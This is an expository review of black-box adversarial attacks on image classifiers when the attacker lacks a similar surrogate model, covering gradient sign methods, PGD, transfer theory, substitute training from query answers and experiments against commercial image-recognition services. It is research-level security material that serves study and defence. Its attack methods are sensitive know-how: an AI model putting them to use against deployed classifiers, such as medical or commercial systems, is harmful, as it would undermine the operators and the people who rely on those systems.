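# Black-box adversarial attacks when no similar surrogate model is available

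## What is a surrogate model, and what else can an attacker know?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters on labelled pictures until the network labels them correctly. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers had shown by 2004 that simple spam filters have the same weakness, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks. This history is from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes.

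The methods of 2013 need the parameters of the target model, which is the model under attack. An attacker who has these parameters has white-box access. With a private system, such as a hospital's diagnosis software, an attacker normally has only black-box access, meaning access without the parameters. The attacker then usually computes the alteration on a different model that they do have, called the surrogate model, and hopes that the same alteration fools the target. This works best when the surrogate has learned a similar task from similar data, so it matters what the attacker can do when no such model is available.

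### The formal definition

Write a picture $x$ as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 (a colour picture has three values per pixel). Let $c(x)$ be its true class and $f$ the classifier, and suppose that $f(x) = c(x)$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq c(x), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

$\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per value, so papers often give the budget in steps of 1/255. For example, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ means that no value may change by more than eight levels. Some attacks cap the overall length of $\delta$ instead of the change to each value.

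An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack must reach one chosen class $t$, so that $f(x+\delta) = t$, which is much harder. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, uses essentially this definition. It also states that the perturbation must not change what the picture really shows, an assumption most papers leave implicit.

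### Gradients and the sign methods

To find $\delta$, the attacker uses a loss function, as in training. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network with parameters $\theta$ does on picture $x$ with label $y$. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$, which is near zero when the network is confidently right. The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes $\theta$ to lower it.

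The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, is a list with one number per pixel value. Its sign tells whether raising that value a little would raise or lower the loss, and its size tells how fast. The software that trains networks computes the whole list in a single backward pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

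$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every value moves by the full budget, each in its harmful direction. (The result may need trimming to stay between 0 and 1.)

Goodfellow and his co-authors use a linear model to explain why such a small perturbation matters. The model's output changes by the sum of each weight times the perturbation to its input value. If each perturbation $\delta_i$ is capped at $\varepsilon$, this sum is largest when $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sign of its weight. The total is then $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values, so the effect grows with $n$ even though the cap stays the same. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ the output changes by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the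 same size has almost no effect, because its contributions cancel on average.

Neural networks are not linear, but they are close enough to linear for the attack to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the digits altered with a budget of 0.25, and a stronger maxout network misclassified 89.4%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white.

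For a targeted attack one subtracts instead of adding and puts the chosen class into the loss, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

The one-step method uses the gradient at the original picture for the entire change, even though the gradient shifts as the picture changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead. At each step they computed a new gradient, moved each value by one level and clipped any value that exceeded the budget. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled web photographs. The one-step attack roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard network, even at the smallest budget of 2 levels,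 but increasing the budget added almost nothing until it reached 32. Small steps did better at every budget below 48 levels. Their later experiments used budgets of at most 16 levels, at which people see only faint noise, if anything.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the iterated attack in its general form, projected gradient descent (PGD):

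$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns the nearest picture that the budget allows. With a per-value budget, this is the trimming that Kurakin's group used. The new element was the use of many random starting points inside the budget. From 100,000 starts per picture, the attack kept ending at nearly the same loss, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence, from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), gives the conjecture decent support but does not prove it. The field has accepted the conjecture, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

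### From the surrogate to the target

All these formulas contain $\theta$. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the surrogate's parameters for $\theta$, runs PGD or a similar method until the surrogate makes an error, and sends the resulting image to the target. The procedure uses no information from the target before that final step, so an attack can succeed completely on the surrogate and still fail on the target.

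Goodfellow's group measured how much an attack weakens when it is transferred between networks. They trained a second maxout network partly on adversarial examples, as a defence, and computed perturbations on it. These made the original network misclassify 40.9% of the altered MNIST digits, compared with 89.4% for the one-step attack with white-box access to the same kind of network. In Mądry's experiments, the hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Both comparisons involve hardened networks, so the figures do not carry over to ordinary ones. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since both networks in the MNIST test had learned from the same data, and Mądry's group describe the transfer attacker as knowing the training data and, roughly, the architecture.

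A same-data surrogate is trained on the target's own training data or on data from the same distribution, meaning similar images from the same kind of source with the same labels. A substitute model is a surrogate that the attacker trains on the target's responses to queries. A query attack uses no surrogate and instead improves its image step by step based on the target's responses.

### Four things an attacker may or may not have

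The term "black-box" covers attackers in very different positions. Suya's group collected 164 attacks from 2014 to 2023, 102 of them published at the main security and machine-learning conferences, and classified each by what the attacker is assumed to have.

One assumption is whether the attacker can query the target, that is, submit inputs and observe the outputs. In the no-query setting, the target receives only the final input. This fits a malware writer who cannot reach the victim's scanner. Even when queries are possible, the attacker may make only a few, because the operator limits the rate or charges a fee, or because the attacker wants to avoid notice.

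If the target answers an attacker's queries, it may return only the winning label (label-only feedback), scores for the few most likely classes, or a probability for every class (score feedback). For example, a face-recognition service that replies only "match" or "no match" gives label-only feedback.

The attacker may also hold pictures, called auxiliary data, which Suya and colleagues grade by quality and quantity. Quality means how much the pictures overlap with the target's training data, in both appearance and labels. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete, and fresh samples from the same distribution count as complete overlap. Quantity is either sufficient or insufficient to train a useful model. The survey sets no fixed threshold, since the number needed depends on the task. A handful of face photographs taken with the same camera and against the same background as the target's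 training set is of the best quality but insufficient in quantity.

An attacker can also use public pretrained models, which are trained networks that anyone can download. Suya's group classify an attack that uses only such models as having no auxiliary data, and they rate quality by the data the downloaded model was trained on.

Part of this grid is empty because none of the 164 attacks assumes plentiful data with partial or no overlap, whatever the access to queries. Yet the survey calls this case "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". An attacker can easily gather many vaguely similar pictures from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private training distribution. The survey's example is an attacker who has ImageNet and targets a medical image classifier.

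The gap is narrower than it sounds, because part of it comes from how the survey classifies attacks. Someone who uses a network trained on ImageNet to attack a medical classifier is indirectly using plentiful but badly matched data. The survey lists attacks with mismatched pretrained models under insufficient data. Some of these also train a network to generate the perturbations, which presumably takes a fair number of images too. The survey found no work that starts from a large mismatched dataset and studies how best to exploit it. For attackers with no queries, no matching data and no pretrained model, it found only one successful attack.

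### NIST's terms

The NIST taxonomy has a much broader scope, including attacks on training data and on chatbots. It classifies attackers by their knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. Its terms overlap with the survey's but don't match them exactly.

| What the attacker has | Suya and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The target's parameters | White-box | White-box (full knowledge, training data included) |
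| Data distributed like the training data, but no parameters | Black-box, complete overlap | Gray-box |
| A probability for every class | Complete confidence vector | Score-based attack |
| Scores for a few top classes | Top-k | No separate term |
| The winning label only | Hard-label | Decision-based attack |
| No answers before the final input | No interactive access | No separate term; transfer attacks fall under "transferability" |

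The gray-box row matters most because much of the research on transfer attacks is described as black-box but uses same-data surrogates. Much of this work is gray-box by NIST's definitions, since the attacker has data distributed like the target's. NIST's black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, and NIST's section on black-box evasion assumes the attacker can send queries. The NIST scheme has no scale for auxiliary data, so an attacker with no queries and no matching data is hard to place in it.

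"Substitute" also has more than one meaning. NIST uses it for any model an attacker trains to stand in for the target, including sets of models trained without querying the target. The narrower sense given above covers only models trained using the target's answers.

### Counting success

Papers report the outcome of an attack in at least four ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable. Suppose the target classifies 80 of 100 test pictures correctly before any attack, and the attack turns 50 of those 80 into errors. Of the 20 pictures the target already had wrong, 12 keep their wrong label, 6 switch to a different wrong label, and 2 become right by accident.

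| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining accuracy | 30 + 2 correct, of 100 | 32% |
| Accuracy drop | 80% minus 32% | 48 points |
| Attack success rate, over pictures first classified correctly | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Attack success rate, over all pictures | 50 + 18 wrong, of 100 | 68% |
| Fooling rate | 50 + 6 + 2 changed labels, of 100 | 58% |

The fooling rate usually counts every change of label, regardless of which label was true. The attack success rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. If it counts wrong answers over all pictures, an attacker who does nothing scores 20% against this target, and more against a less accurate one. Most of the evaluations in Suya's survey avoid this problem by attacking only pictures that the target classifies correctly. An accuracy drop may also be reported as a fraction of the original accuracy, which would make it 60% here. For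 a targeted attack, only pictures that the target assigns to the chosen class count as successes. If 8 of the 80 did so, the targeted success rate would be 10%, however many others were misclassified.

### Universal perturbations and fine-tuning

The attacks described so far compute a new $\delta$ for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that makes the classifier err when added to most pictures. As Vassilev and colleagues summarize the original method, it builds the pattern up over a set of pictures sampled from the data distribution, and the finished pattern also works to some extent on networks of other designs. The attacker computes the pattern once and can then reuse it on new pictures. But the method needs sample pictures of the right kind, which the attacker may not have.

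Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on data for a specific task. The owner of a private classifier may have built it by fine-tuning a public model. An attacker with a small set of suitable pictures may also fine-tune a public model into a passable surrogate when training one from scratch would fail.

### What "no similar surrogate" means

An attacker lacks a similar surrogate model only when they can't find a downloadable model for the target's task and also have too little matching data to train one.

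"Task" has a strict meaning here. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), defines it as the true relation between inputs and outputs that a model is meant to learn, and treats different sets of classes as different tasks. The common version of ImageNet has 1,000 object categories and about 1.28 million training pictures. A network trained on it is an excellent image classifier, but it is not a model for grading skin lesions. "Matching data" means complete overlap in Suya's sense, with the right kind of picture and the right labels. How many pictures are too few depends on the task and, because of fine-tuning, on which public models are available, so there is no sharp line between enough data and too little.

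Under these two conditions, the attacker may still be able to query the target model. They may also have any number of unrelated images, perhaps a dozen relevant ones, and public models for other tasks.

The term "no-box" does not describe this situation, despite how it sounds. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) formally define a no-box attacker as one who sends no queries but knows a family of models that includes the target and has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data. They call their assumptions about data "relatively weak", which is true compared with earlier work that used the same training set as the target. But an attacker facing a hospital's private classifier may have no similar dataset, and so would not meet the definition.

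## Why must a surrogate resemble the target?

A transfer attack takes the direction of each change from the surrogate's gradient, and the change harms the target only where the target's gradient has the same sign. This is easy to check by hand for a linear classifier, because its gradient is its list of weights.

### A linear example

Suppose a target has four inputs and the weights $w = (0.5, -0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and returns class A if the total is above zero and class B otherwise. An input from class A has a total of 0.05, which is its margin, and the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon = 0.06$.

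With white-box access, the attacker lowers the three inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The score falls by $0.06 \times (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.066$ to −0.016, which flips the decision to class B.

The surrogate's weights only need to have the same signs as the target's. A surrogate with the weights $(0.1, -0.9, 0.3, 0.3)$ differs from the target in magnitude but matches its signs, so it leads to the same perturbation and the attack still succeeds. If the surrogate's first weight is negative, however, the attacker raises the first input, which adds 0.03 to the target's score, while the other three changes together subtract 0.036. The score falls by only 0.006, to 0.044, and the target still returns class A. The attacker can't detect this failure by testing on the surrogate, because the same perturbation has the largest possible effect there.

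It also matters which sign is wrong. If the fourth weight, the smallest, has the wrong sign, the fall is 0.054, just enough to flip the decision. If the third weight has the wrong sign, the fall is 0.042, which is too small to flip it.

Writing $\hat w$ for the surrogate's weights, the fall in the target's score is

$$\Delta = \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat w_i)\, w_i .$$

Every weight whose sign the surrogate has right adds its size to the sum, and every other weight subtracts its size. If a share $p$ of the signs agree, and agreement has nothing to do with the size of the weight, the expected fall is

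$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon\,(2p-1) \sum_i |w_i| .$$

At $p = 1$ the transfer attack equals the white-box attack. At $p = 0.75$ it has half the effect, and at $p = 0.5$ it has none, because the surrogate is no better than a coin toss for each input. Below $p = 0.5$, the perturbation makes the target more confident in the right answer.

Real pictures have far more than four inputs, which helps the attacker. In the earlier colour-picture example with a budget of 1/255, full agreement moves the score by about 590 times the average weight. If only 51% of the signs agree, 2% of that effect remains, or about 12 average weights. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by about 1.5 average weights, assuming the weights are of similar size. So a surrogate barely better than chance can still move the score about eight times as far as noise does, though whether this flips the decision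 depends on the margin.

### Gradient alignment in neural networks

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for a small enough change the gradient of its loss can stand in for the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this approximation to estimate how much damage survives a transfer. Let $\nabla \ell$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\nabla \hat\ell$ that of the surrogate's. If the budget caps the overall length of the perturbation, the attacker's best step has length $\varepsilon$ and points along $\nabla \hat\ell$. The target's loss then rises by about

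$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has $\cos\theta = 1$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of the white-box damage that remains after transfer. With a cap on each value, the factor $2p-1$ from the linear example plays the same part.

The length $\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert$ depends only on the target, so some targets are easier to fool whatever the surrogate. Demontis and her co-workers also consider a factor missing from the formula: how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack may exploit a weakness specific to that surrogate.

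They tested this on handwritten eights and nines, with 5,900 digits to train the target, another 5,900 to train the surrogate, and no queries to the target. For each of six kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks, they trained a complex version and a simpler one. When the gradients of two models aligned better, the perturbations computed on them were more alike, and the transfer attack came closer to matching the white-box attack. Attacks computed on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, because the loss of those surrogates was smoother and more stable. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data, 1,180 digits, did about as well as those trained on all of it. The main findings also held for a detector of malicious Android apps.

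This is good evidence that alignment matters, but it comes from small models and two-class tasks, and the formula is less exact for larger perturbations. Both training sets also always came from the same source, so the result with 1,180 digits shows that an attacker can manage with little data from that source, but not whether data from a different source would work. An attacker also cannot use alignment to pick a surrogate in advance, because measuring it requires the target's gradient.

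Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a more general theory. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, they prove an upper bound on how badly an adversarial example can be expected to do against an unknown target. The bound depends on how badly the example does on the surrogates, how sharply the surrogates' loss changes around it, and how much the surrogates and the target differ in their weaknesses. That difference can be large even when the data are identical. Their example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, whose designs and training methods have little in common. The theory assumes that all the models perform the same task, so it offers no guarantee for a surrogate that has learned other classes.

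### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The alignment formula does not explain why two networks that start from different random parameters would have similar gradients. Goodfellow's group suggested that models trained for the same task learn similar functions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews this explanation alongside several later ones. The most influential later explanation attributes the similarity to the data.

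Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

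$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it predicts the class well on ordinary pictures but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. The shape of an ear is presumably robust, while a faint regularity in texture may not be. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature alike because it only rewards prediction.

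Their main experiment tests whether such fragile features exist. They perturbed each training picture, say of a dog, until a standard network classified it as another class, say cat, and then relabelled it as cat. To a person, the whole new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 63.3% accuracy when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same new label, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that predicts the classes of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

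To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and his co-authors trained five network designs on a set of this kind built with a ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on ordinary test pictures were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. This is the expected result if transfer happens because two models rely on the same fragile features.

On this account, the features belong to the data distribution, and a network trained on different pictures may never learn them. This is the best theoretical reason to expect surrogates trained on the same data to do better than others. But the transfer experiment varied only the network's design, not the source of the data, and it rests on a correlation across five designs. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that fragile features cannot explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that do not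 use them. These count against the theory as a complete explanation of adversarial examples, but because they did not transfer, they somewhat support it as an explanation of transfer.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Two sets of animal photographs from different sources have many visible patterns in common, so models trained on them could plausibly share some fragile features too. A surrogate trained on different data from the target could therefore still help, though it would be nearly useless if fragile features were arbitrary quirks of one dataset. The argument does not establish how different the two datasets can be, for example whether a surrogate trained on photographs would work against a model trained on X-rays.

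*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) approaches the question through geometry. Around a given picture there are usually many directions in which a small step causes an error, and together they span an adversarial subspace. The more dimensions the subspaces of two models have, the more likely they are to overlap. The number of dimensions is the number of perpendicular directions that cause an error. If an error requires only a share $\alpha$ of the effect of a full step along the gradient, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can cause it, because the squares of their shares cannot add up to more than 1. A model that errs at a fifth of the full effect has up to 25 such directions.

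Tramèr and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on MNIST digits and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks trained on the same digits, a type more common in image classification, they found 15 directions, and only about 2 transferred.

They also measured the distance between decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes from one class to another. In the adversarial direction, the average digit was 1.64 units from the first network's boundary, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. An attacker who modestly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too. The surrogate's boundaries need to resemble the target's only near the pictures under attack. Suya and colleagues also say that transfer depends on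 this kind of similarity.

Two further experiments by Tramèr's group help separate the role of the data from that of the model. In one, they used no surrogate and moved each image of a handwritten three or seven a fixed distance toward the average image of the other class. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. The data alone were enough for a crude attack, though the averages came from the same digits the models were trained on.

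The other experiment shows that shared data do not guarantee transfer. The researchers trained a linear and a quadratic model on the threes and sevens, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two. They then altered two central pixels in every picture so that the pair had opposite signs in a three and equal signs in a seven. The product of the two values then predicted the class perfectly, but only the quadratic model could use it. After training on the altered pictures, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other. The example is artificial, and Tramèr's group leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way, but it refutes the idea that any two accurate but vulnerable models for the same task must share adversarial examples.

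### Why a targeted attack needs a closer match

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen class scores higher than all the others, which number 999 on ImageNet.

Suppose the target scores a picture at 5.0 for dog, 3.8 for fox and 3.5 for cat, and the attacker wants it classified as a cat. A perturbation computed on the surrogate lowers the target's dog score by 1.0, raises its cat score by 0.6 and raises its fox score by 0.4. The new scores are 4.0 for dog, 4.1 for cat and 4.2 for fox, so the target classifies the picture as a fox. This is a success for an untargeted attack but a failure for a targeted one. The surrogate correctly predicted that the dog score would fall and the cat score would rise, but its prediction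 for fox was slightly wrong.

In terms of Ilyas's theory, an untargeted attack can succeed just by damaging the evidence for the true class. A targeted attack must also add features that the target uses to recognize the chosen class, so the surrogate must use similar features for that class. Liu and co-workers found in 2017 that untargeted examples transferred easily between large models, while targeted ones rarely kept their chosen label, as the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports.

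A surrogate built for another task may not have the attacker's chosen class $t$ at all. The targeted formula uses the loss $J(\theta, x, t)$, which cannot be computed for a model without that class. For example, a network trained on ImageNet has no output for "malignant melanoma". The attacker must then optimise something other than the class score, and researchers have designed losses for such mismatched surrogates.

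### What mismatch costs

Measuring how much a mismatch between surrogate and target weakens an attack requires changing one thing at a time. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) offers a framework for this, named after three things on which the attacker and defender may match or differ: dataset source, model architecture and class balance (how evenly the training pictures are spread over the classes). *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the framework to classifiers that tell genuine pictures from generated ones. It keeps the class balance matched, which leaves four cases: both dataset and architecture match, only the architecture differs, only the dataset differs, or both differ.

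The experiments described so far, including those of Demontis and Ilyas, fall into the first two cases, because the models always learned from the same kind of data. The DUMB framework has no category for the hardest situation, in which the surrogate has different classes from the target. An attacker who has no model for the target's task is in that situation.

In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what happens when the attacker lacks the target's data. They first listed 18 published attacks and found that most had been tested on surrogates and targets with overlapping training data. For their own tests, they downloaded about two million pictures by searching Flickr and Google's image search for the ImageNet class names. They removed irrelevant pictures by hand from the classes they used, about a quarter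 of the total, and trained surrogates on roughly 1,000 pictures per class. Some surrogates recognised only two classes (for example, tank and not-tank), while others recognised 14 or about 25.

They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into universal perturbations, to fool one or more of these surrogates. The targets were three standard networks trained on ImageNet itself. Their accuracy fell by an average of 20.5 points with a single two-class surrogate, 33.6 points with three two-class surrogates, and 61.0 points with the best set of four surrogates. It fell by 71.9 points with four surrogates that shared the targets' training data and all 1,000 of their classes.

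The difference between 20.5 and 71.9 overstates the effect of the missing data, because the numbers of surrogates and classes also changed. Each row below gives a fairer comparison by keeping the combination of networks the same, and shows the drop in accuracy in points.

| Surrogates used together | Downloaded pictures, 14 classes | Downloaded pictures, about 25 classes | Target's own data, 1,000 classes |
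|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Surrogates that shared the target's data and classes caused drops 4 to 14 points larger than surrogates trained on about 25 classes. For the first combination, the number of classes mattered more. The drop was 33.6 points with two classes and 53.9 with about 25, although all the pictures came from the same download. A network that only separates tanks from everything else can rely on a few crude cues, so its gradient carries little information about the cues a broader classifier uses. For the other two combinations, going from 14 to about 25 classes made little difference, and in the last row the drop shrank slightly, which suggests that differences of a few points may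 be noise.

These figures probably understate the difficulty for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's data. The pictures were collected using ImageNet's class names, so the attacker knew what the target had learned to recognise. ImageNet consists of web photographs, so the downloaded pictures were also close to its distribution. Jalwana and colleagues tested only six classes (trailer truck, tank, police van, military uniform, gorilla and koala), and the surrogates had been trained to recognise all of them. Most of the surrogates came from the same families of networks as the targets, such as ResNet-18 against ResNet-50. Someone attacking a private medical classifier could not count on any of these advantages, so the effect of mismatch between medical models has to be measured separately.

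The choice of attack also had a large effect. With two-class surrogates, using a different generator or a single fixed pattern reduced the average drop from 20.5 points to between 10.7 and 14.3. Jalwana's group also reversed the roles, using ImageNet networks as surrogates and their own models as targets. The drops then ranged from 27 to 59 points, with no steady pattern. They state no perturbation budget for these tests, so the drops can be compared only with each other.

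Attacks on commercial services test a real mismatch between surrogate and target, and nobody outside the company knows how large it is. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing their training data or network designs. The services also used far larger sets of labels than the surrogates. For object recognition, the researchers trained surrogates on about 500 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes. They combined different networks, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings and tested each on the same 200 pictures.

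Success was difficult to define because a service may label a baseball "sports" or "sphere", and it usually returns several labels at once. For each service, Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class, and they ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an altered picture as misclassified if none of the remaining labels was acceptable for its true class.

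Averaged over the ResNet surrogates and all nine algorithms, the misclassification rate was between 6% and 23%, depending on the service. An attacker who picked a setting at random would expect these rates, and some settings did better. Even so, the averages are low for untargeted attacks. The rate is a share of all altered pictures sent, so it may include some that the service would have mislabelled anyway. There was also no surrogate trained on the same data as the service for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure was due to mismatch and how much to other properties of the services.

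The researchers also counted how often a service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate, which happened for 3% to 10% of the pictures. They take this as evidence against the view that targeted attacks almost never transfer. The evidence is weak, however, because the wrong label only had to appear among the service's answers, possibly beside the correct one. The attacker also did not choose the label in most cases, since seven of the nine algorithms were untargeted and the researchers used whatever label the surrogate gave.

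Some recommendations from laboratory studies did not carry over to these services. No network design was consistently the best surrogate, and the number of layers made no clear difference for object recognition. This doesn't strictly contradict Demontis's finding about simple surrogates, because her group measured complexity by how unstable the loss was, while Mao's group counted layers and parameters. Starting from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet lowered the attacks' misclassification rate by about 2 percentage points, although it made the surrogates more accurate.

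The one-step sign method did about 7 points better than PGD, even though PGD is much stronger with white-box access. One likely reason is that many small steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Another is that the one-step method changes every pixel value by the full budget, which makes the perturbation larger overall. Mao's group found that overall size correlated with successful transfer much more strongly than the largest change to any single value did. Part of the one-step method's advantage may therefore have little to do with how well the surrogate matches the target.

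## Can the attacker train a substitute on the target's answers?

An attacker who has no model like the target may still train a substitute if the target accepts queries, since each answer turns an unlabelled image into a training example. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that a few thousand answers can be enough for handwritten digits, even if the target returns only its predicted label.

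### Growing a training set from a few images

The attacker begins with a small seed set, for example ten pictures of each digit, and sends it to the target for labels. They train a first substitute on the labelled pictures. It will be poor, but the attacker can compute its gradients, and they use these to make one new picture from each picture $x$ in the set:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big).$$

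Here $c$ is the target's label for $x$, $F_c$ is the substitute's output for that class, and $\lambda$ is a step size, usually 0.1. The target labels the new pictures, the attacker retrains the substitute on the old and new pictures, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the attacker uses the substitute for an ordinary transfer attack.

Papernot and colleagues call the middle step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, and the formula uses the row for class $c$. The new pictures lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's answers on them help locate the boundaries between classes. The group also tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes trained this way did not learn.

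Each round doubles the set, and each picture requires one query, so $n$ seeds lead to $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can let the set double for three rounds and then add only 400 pictures per round, each made from a randomly chosen existing one. Ten rounds then take $100 \cdot 2^3 + 400 \cdot 7 = 3{,}600$ queries.

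### The MetaMind experiment

For their main test, Papernot's group uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company whose online service trained neural networks automatically. The resulting classifier was 94.97% accurate. The group could not see its design or parameters, and queries returned only a label.

The group attacked MetaMind's classifier twice, training a substitute from a different seed set each time with six rounds of augmentation. The first set held 150 images from the MNIST test set, which means 9,600 queries by the doubling rule. The substitute was only 81.2% accurate, but when the researchers used it to alter all 10,000 test digits with the one-step sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. The second set held 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After 6,400 queries, that substitute was 67.0% accurate, and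 the target misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits.

The trackpad result matters more to an attacker without matching data, because none of its seeds came from MNIST. Both error rates cover all the pictures, including the roughly 5% that the target would have got wrong without the attack, but this makes little difference when the rates are so high.

A change of 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 levels, which would be easy to notice in a photograph. The attack is much less successful with a smaller budget. In a related test on a digit classifier the group had trained itself, it succeeded on 85% of pictures at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ but only 22% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

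Digits are also easy to learn. There are only ten classes, each picture has 784 values, and ten examples of a digit show much of how it can vary. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a classifier of photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) to over 84% accuracy using only random noise as queries. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) tried noise on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and their copy scored 10%, the same as guessing.

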